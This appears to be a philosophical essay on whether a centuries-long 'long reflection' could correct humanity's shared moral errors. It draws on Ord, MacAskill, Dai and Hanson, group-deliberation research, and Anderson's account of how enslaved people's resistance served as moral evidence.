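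Ambardekar replies to the second argument that Kornblith considers only people who reflect alone. Other people are much better than we are at finding faults in our arguments. In an experiment by Emmanuel Trouche and colleagues, participants saw their own earlier arguments presented as someone else's. More than half of those who did not recognize the arguments as their own rejected them, and they were more likely to reject invalid ones. They already knew enough to find their mistakes, but had not looked hard enough when they knew the arguments were their own.

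Groups also do well on puzzles such as this one: if 5 machines take 5 minutes to make 5 widgets, how long would 100 machines take to make 100 widgets? Many people say 100 minutes, but the answer is 5 minutes. Ambardekar cites a report that 83% of people working alone get at least one of three such questions wrong, while people in groups of three or more get them all right. Often one person sees the answer and can prove it to the rest.

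Answers to moral questions are harder to prove in this way. Ambardekar claims only that Kornblith hasn't shown that shared reflection is unreliable, and grants that discussion among like-minded people can make their views more extreme. A group is good at finding mistakes that some of its members don't share. The Knobheads would probably be quick to notice bad arguments for killing the children, and would then look for better ones.

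## What would let a long reflection find errors it cannot see from within?

Supporters of a long reflection want to give humanity thousands of years to think. More time would not by itself correct the Knobheads' errors, so supporters need a reason to expect that a long reflection would remove such errors.

In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord divides humanity's future into three stages. People first reach existential security, where the risk of extinction or another disaster that permanently ruins humanity's prospects is low and stays low. They then work out what is of value, and only afterwards start filling the wider universe with it. In *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea* (2021), the economist Robin Hanson quotes Ord's suggestion that the middle stage might take "centuries (or more)" and Wei Dai's that it might take "thousands or millions of years".

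MacAskill adds some safeguards against error in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). He wants many societies to live by different values, with none strong enough to conquer the rest and people fairly free to move between them. If people leave one society for another, he counts that as some evidence that the second is better for those who moved. He would discourage lying and brainwashing, because they can spread an idea whether or not it is true. He doesn't think faster population or economic growth makes a society morally better.

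### A contented world that has gone wrong

In *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that a peaceful, rich and happy future could still be only a small fraction as good as it might have been. One of their reasons is that the value of a future may be more like a product of several factors than a sum. The factors might include how many people there are, how well they live, and how they treat beings unlike themselves. Suppose there are five factors and a society reaches 80% of the best possible level on each. If value is the average of the factors, the society has achieved 80% of what it could have. If value is their product, it has achieved 0.8⁵, or about 33%. With a product, a society that reached only 5% on one factor could achieve at most 5% overall, however well it did on the others.

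People living in such a future may have no complaints. MacAskill compares two worlds with the same enormous number of people, one where every life is different and one where all the lives are exact copies of a single, very slightly happier life. Philosophers' impartial theories for comparing populations favour the copies, but most people's intuition strongly favours variety. If the intuition is right, choosing the copies would be a terrible mistake, yet everyone in that world would enjoy their life and say so.

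How worrying this is depends on one's moral view. MacAskill and Moorhouse call a view "easygoing" if it counts many different good futures as nearly the best possible. On such a view, a contented world has little left to gain. They argue that most plausible views are "fussy" instead, and that people who accept a fussy view can't treat general contentment as a sign that they have avoided serious error.

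### Dai and Ord on whether time is enough

Dai posted *The Long (Self-)Correction* on 24 July 2026, partly to object to the word "reflection", which suggests that people mainly need more time to think. Dai lists eight flaws that more thinking might not fix. For example, people are bad at philosophy and don't realise how bad they are. They fall for whole systems of plausible argument, such as Ayn Rand's Objectivism or dialectical materialism, the official philosophy of the Soviet Union. They also don't understand what philosophy is, so they don't know how to get better at it.

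Overconfidence is especially dangerous in a process that stops when its members think they have finished. Suppose a society acts on a moral conclusion once its philosophers are 95% sure, and when they are this sure they are right only 60% of the time. The society expects to be wrong in one of every twenty decisions, but it will be wrong in about eight. Since nobody has the right answers to compare with their conclusions, the philosophers can't discover from their record that they are overconfident.

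In the discussion of *The Long (Self-)Correction*, Ord said he agreed with so much of the paper that he saw its proposal and the long reflection as parts of the same thing. He thinks the "very messy process" of philosophy, politics, civil society and religion has made people much better over thousands of years, and that the long reflection would continue it. If people remove the traps and allow enough time, he thinks "we should get there". He is wary of organising the process formally, because the structure could itself be a trap. He also said he wasn't sure how to turn "humans are bad at philosophy" into a meaningful statement.

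Ord and Dai still disagree about what should come first. Ord would deal with the immediate dangers before starting the long reflection. Dai doubts that humanity can be secure until it has corrected most of its flaws, since an early mistake in the reflection could itself be a permanent disaster. Ord accepts that there may be traps along the way, but expects them to develop slowly enough for people to notice and avoid them.

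Slow traps could be harder to notice than fast ones. Suppose that every year a town replaces its standard ruler with a copy that is 0.1% longer. No carpenter would see a difference between one year's ruler and the next, but after a century the standard would be about 10% too long. Comparing it with an old ruler would reveal the change. A commenter in the same discussion suggests using the values of 2026 as a similar fixed reference for morality. On this view, if nearly everyone later came to hold values that people in 2026 would hate, that would be a sign that some harmful ideology had taken over. Such a comparison can show that values have changed, but not whether they have improved. The commenter points out that earlier civilisations would have used the same method to preserve the obedience of wives.

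Both Ord and Dai base their hopes on past moral progress, which Dai calls mysterious. Another commenter thinks there is no mystery, because machines have made it easier to treat others decently. A rich person in 1526 had many uses for a slave, while a rich person in 2026 can hire services and buy appliances instead. The commenter's evidence is that people say they oppose cruelty to animals but keep paying for it. This explanation is surely incomplete, since Britain abolished slavery in most of its empire while plantation owners were still fighting to keep it. But to the extent that it is right, more centuries of argument would not by themselves bring more moral progress.

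### What a pause might take away

Hanson calls the long reflection a "spectacularly bad idea". He argues that ordinary small choices add up within decades to changes that would be extremely hard to reverse. Preventing them for centuries would require something like a world government. People would grow used to a static world devoted to debating values and might come to see it as ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could keep it going forever.

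Other critics worry that people would reason less well in such a world. Hunters with wrong beliefs about animals go hungry, and a firm that misjudges its customers loses money. People who face such consequences learn to think carefully, which can also help them in moral philosophy. If mistakes no longer led to losses in war, trade and expansion, ideas might spread mainly because they were enjoyable, flattering or dangerous to question. Without economic growth, people could get richer only at one another's expense, so they would have more reason to use moral arguments against each other.

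These critics have a good point about factual mistakes. British engineers discovered that the accepted speed of light was wrong because they needed accurate distances to guide bombers. But competition is a poor test of moral beliefs. Slave plantations made money for generations, and victory in war is evidence only of military strength. As He and Libgober showed for firms, a false belief can even help whoever holds it.

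Ord replies that Hanson is attacking a straw man, since neither Ord nor MacAskill has proposed a ban on all new technology. They want to delay only radical steps, such as building superintelligent AI or spreading through the galaxy, until people can be sure the risk is low or unavoidable. Trade, medicine, elections and most scientific research could continue, along with the tests they provide. This answers most of the worry about stagnation, although preventing any society from becoming too powerful, as MacAskill wants, would still limit some kinds of competition.

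The case for waiting is that people can recover from a delay but may not recover from an irreversible mistake. Ord has calculated that humanity could wait up to millions of years before losing an appreciable part of what it could achieve. If humanity would lose 1% of that by waiting a million years, and the loss builds up steadily, it would lose 0.01% by waiting ten thousand years. The shorter wait would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of a mistake that would lose all of it by more than 0.01 percentage points.

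But if ten thousand quiet years made people worse at moral thinking, the same calculation would count against waiting. The lost time hardly matters in either case, so the choice depends mainly on whether people would be more or less likely to discover their mistakes during the reflection.

### Does discussion remove a shared bias?

Much of the reflection would consist of people talking to each other. In a 1996 review, the psychologists Norbert Kerr, Robert MacCoun and Geoffrey Kramer found that groups were sometimes more biased than individuals and sometimes less. They used mathematical models to show that this depends on how common the bias is, how large the group is, and how its members reach a decision.

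The table shows how much the decision rule matters in a simple case. It compares groups that follow the majority with groups in which anyone who sees the right answer can convince the rest. Each group has five randomly chosen members, who would each give either the right answer or one shared biased answer if asked alone.

| Individuals who give the biased answer | Groups that do so if the majority decides | Groups that do so if one correct member can convince the rest |
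|---|---|---|
| 30% | 16% | 0.2% |
| 60% | 68% | 8% |
| 80% | 94% | 33% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

The last column suits puzzles with provable answers, such as the one about machines and widgets. The middle column is probably a better guide to moral disagreements. If a majority rule applies, discussion corrects a bias held by a minority but spreads one held by most people.

Some arguments are also more likely to succeed than others. R. Scott Tindale and colleagues proposed that when a group's members all think about a problem in the same way, an answer that fits this way of thinking is easier to defend and can win even with fewer supporters. For example, evenly split groups in mock jury experiments acquit more often than they convict, because everyone accepts that a reasonable doubt favours the defendant. Jurors are right to share that standard, but the Knobheads share a bad one, which would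 help the wrong side in every debate about the children.

In 2005, David Schkade, Reid Hastie and Cass Sunstein had small groups of people discuss a climate treaty, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Each group came entirely from either Boulder, a liberal city in Colorado, or Colorado Springs, a conservative one. Afterwards the Boulder groups were more liberal, the Colorado Springs groups were more conservative, and members of the same group agreed with each other more. If the questions had right answers on the researchers' scales, discussion can't have moved both cities towards them. But someone who watched only one city's groups would have seen people listen to arguments and come to agree.

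Mixing people with different views seems to help. The political scientist James Fishkin runs "deliberative polls", in which randomly selected citizens discuss issues in mixed groups, with trained moderators and balanced briefing papers. These groups have not consistently become more extreme. This supports MacAskill's wish for a variety of cultures.

Groups can also fail to use what their members know. Suppose three people must choose between two candidates, Ann and Ben. They all know about Ben's three strengths. Ann has four, but each person knows about only two of them, one that everyone knows about and one that no one else does. All three therefore prefer Ben. If they pooled what they know, they would choose Ann.

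Garold Stasser and William Titus began experiments of this kind in 1985. In 2012, Li Lu and colleagues combined 65 such studies and found that groups with scattered information were eight times less likely to choose the best option than groups whose members all had the full information. People mostly discussed what they all already knew. The committee that prefers Ben could find its mistake without outside help, but because its members all agree, they have little reason to keep talking.

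### Evidence from people who were enslaved

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson thinks powerful people seldom discover through reflection alone how badly they are treating others. In *Pragmatism and Moral Progress* (2023), she asks how anyone can tell whether a change in social norms is progress without assuming the answer. She suggests looking at how the change came about. If people changed their norms because they learned something or reduced a bias, that is a reason to think the new norms are better. Doctors similarly trust a drug trial more if neither patients nor staff know who received the drug, whatever the trial finds.

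Elizabeth Anderson's main example is the abolition of slavery. In the Prindle Institute for Ethics' *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018), she discusses the eighteenth-century French philosopher Nicolas de Condorcet, who argued that women should have equal rights immediately because their rights were being violated. He said that slavery violated rights too, but he proposed freeing slaves over decades, partly to protect their owners from ruin. Anderson concludes that he was biased. Comparing his two arguments might have shown him this, but he could also have explained the difference by saying that sudden emancipation would wreck the economy.

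General principles didn't settle the dispute over slavery, because its defenders accepted many of them. When abolitionists appealed to the Golden Rule, for example, some slaveholders replied that it required them to treat slaves as they would want to be treated if they were slaves, not to free them. Many slaveholders also insisted that slaves were better off than wage workers in the North, who could lose their jobs whenever business was bad.

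Anderson thinks the behaviour of enslaved people was powerful evidence against this claim. They kept escaping to the North, while no stream of free workers went south asking to be enslaved. Some people want to leave almost any way of life, but if that were the only reason for the escapes, people would have moved in both directions. Enslaved people also left plantations without permission, broke tools, and killed and ate their owners' pigs. Anderson saw each act of resistance as a refusal to accept the system.

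She counts this as moral evidence because she thinks the principles of right and wrong are those everyone could agree to live by. Philosophers can't find out what other people would accept just by imagining it. When hundreds of thousands of people organise against a rule, that is strong evidence that not everyone could agree to live by it.

After emancipation, freed people also helped decide what freedom would mean. In *The Quest for Free Labor*, Anderson (2014) studied the systems of free labour that Haiti, Jamaica and the United States tried after slavery. Freed people in all three countries fought over the terms of their work. Anderson concludes that they won more freedom than many white abolitionists' arguments supported, and that their actions partly corrected racist beliefs about them.

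This is a very general lesson to draw from the end of slavery. Children have gained legal protection in many countries, and animals have gained some, without organising for it, so reflection by people who don't suffer from a practice must achieve something on its own. Anderson's evidence shows that resistance can reveal what reflection has missed, but not that moral progress always depends on resistance.

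### Who decides what the evidence means?

Resistance is an external anchor to the extent that it doesn't depend on what the people in power believe. Slaveholders could not stop escapes by making their theory more coherent, but they could explain them away. In 1851 the Louisiana physician Samuel Cartwright claimed that slaves who ran away had a mental illness, which he named "drapetomania", so on his theory more escapes meant more illness. He thought that proper treatment by their masters, including whipping in some cases, would prevent it.

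People also disagreed about the results of emancipation. Jamaica's sugar production fell sharply after slavery ended there in the 1830s, partly because many freed people left the plantations to farm land of their own. Many planters took the fall as proof that freed people were lazy. The experiment had failed if it was a test of how much sugar Jamaica could export, but the same figures were partly a sign of success if it was a test of whether people could live better as free farmers than as slaves. Anderson therefore wants the people affected to help design such experiments and interpret the results, because someone is then more likely to correct a systematic bias.

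But this still requires moral judgment. Slaveholders resisted too, and hundreds of thousands of Southerners fought a war to defend a slaveholding society. If organised refusal shows that people can't live together under a rule, it seems to count against abolition as well. Anderson can reply that people who profit from a system are more biased in its favour, so their complaints deserve less weight than those of the people it harms. That seems right, but a slaveholder would disagree about who was being harmed.

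A protest is a good reason to investigate a practice, but the lack of one is weak evidence that the practice is harmless, especially if its supporters have decided who can protest. The Knobheads kill children too young to organise a protest. Farm animals can struggle and cry out but can't explain what they object to, and people who don't exist yet can do neither. MacAskill describes a more troubling case, in which a future society designs digital workers to approve of their miserable lives. The workers might campaign against any attempt to free them.

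Migration is useful but similarly limited evidence. Moving is expensive, so people who move probably do prefer their new society. But they may be attracted by wealth that it takes from others, and the worst-treated people may be unable to leave. If the rules of the long reflection stop large countries from growing, migrants may also be unable to go where they most want to live.

### Trying things that can be undone

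Trying something can reveal a mistake that careful deliberation missed. Anderson points out that people often regret decisions they made with all the available information, because living with a choice is different from imagining it. A participant in the discussion of *The Long (Self-)Correction* gives the example of a high-school student who is sure they want to be a doctor, trains for ten years, and discovers in the first month of work that they hate it. The doctor can still change careers, but if humanity converted the whole universe into matter that experiences simple pleasure, nobody would be left to notice the mistake.

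Whether a trial can reveal an error depends on why people hold the belief. Suppose the Knobheads kill children without lumps because they think such children grow up violent. They could let a hundred of these children live on an island and count their crimes thirty years later. If the children grew up peaceful, the Knobheads would have lost their reason for killing them. But if they think lacking a lump is reason enough to kill a child, that result would not contradict their belief.

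The trial might also change their minds if the islanders' guards and teachers came to love these children after years with them. We would call this moral learning, but a loyal Knobhead might call it corruption and replace the staff. People can make it harder to dismiss an unwelcome result if they write down beforehand what would count against their view and let someone who disagrees help choose the test. Scientists take similar precautions against favoring the results they hope for. This works only if the Knobheads are willing to name a result that would make them reconsider.

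Such trials also take time, and faster thinking may not shorten them. In *How long is the long reflection?*, Torges (2026) notes that some people now think AI could shorten the reflection from thousands of years to weeks or months. Torges agrees that AI could help discover facts much faster, but thinks that changing one's values takes experience and practice, which can take much of a human life. An AI could simulate a wiser version of someone and report that this version values a certain crystal above all else. The person still wouldn't value the crystal, and would have to decide whether this value was wise or the simulation had gone wrong.

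The same is true of testing a way of life. To find out how people feel at sixty about their upbringing, someone has to wait sixty years or trust a simulation. The simulation's designers would have to decide how those people would react, and might build in the mistake the test was supposed to reveal.
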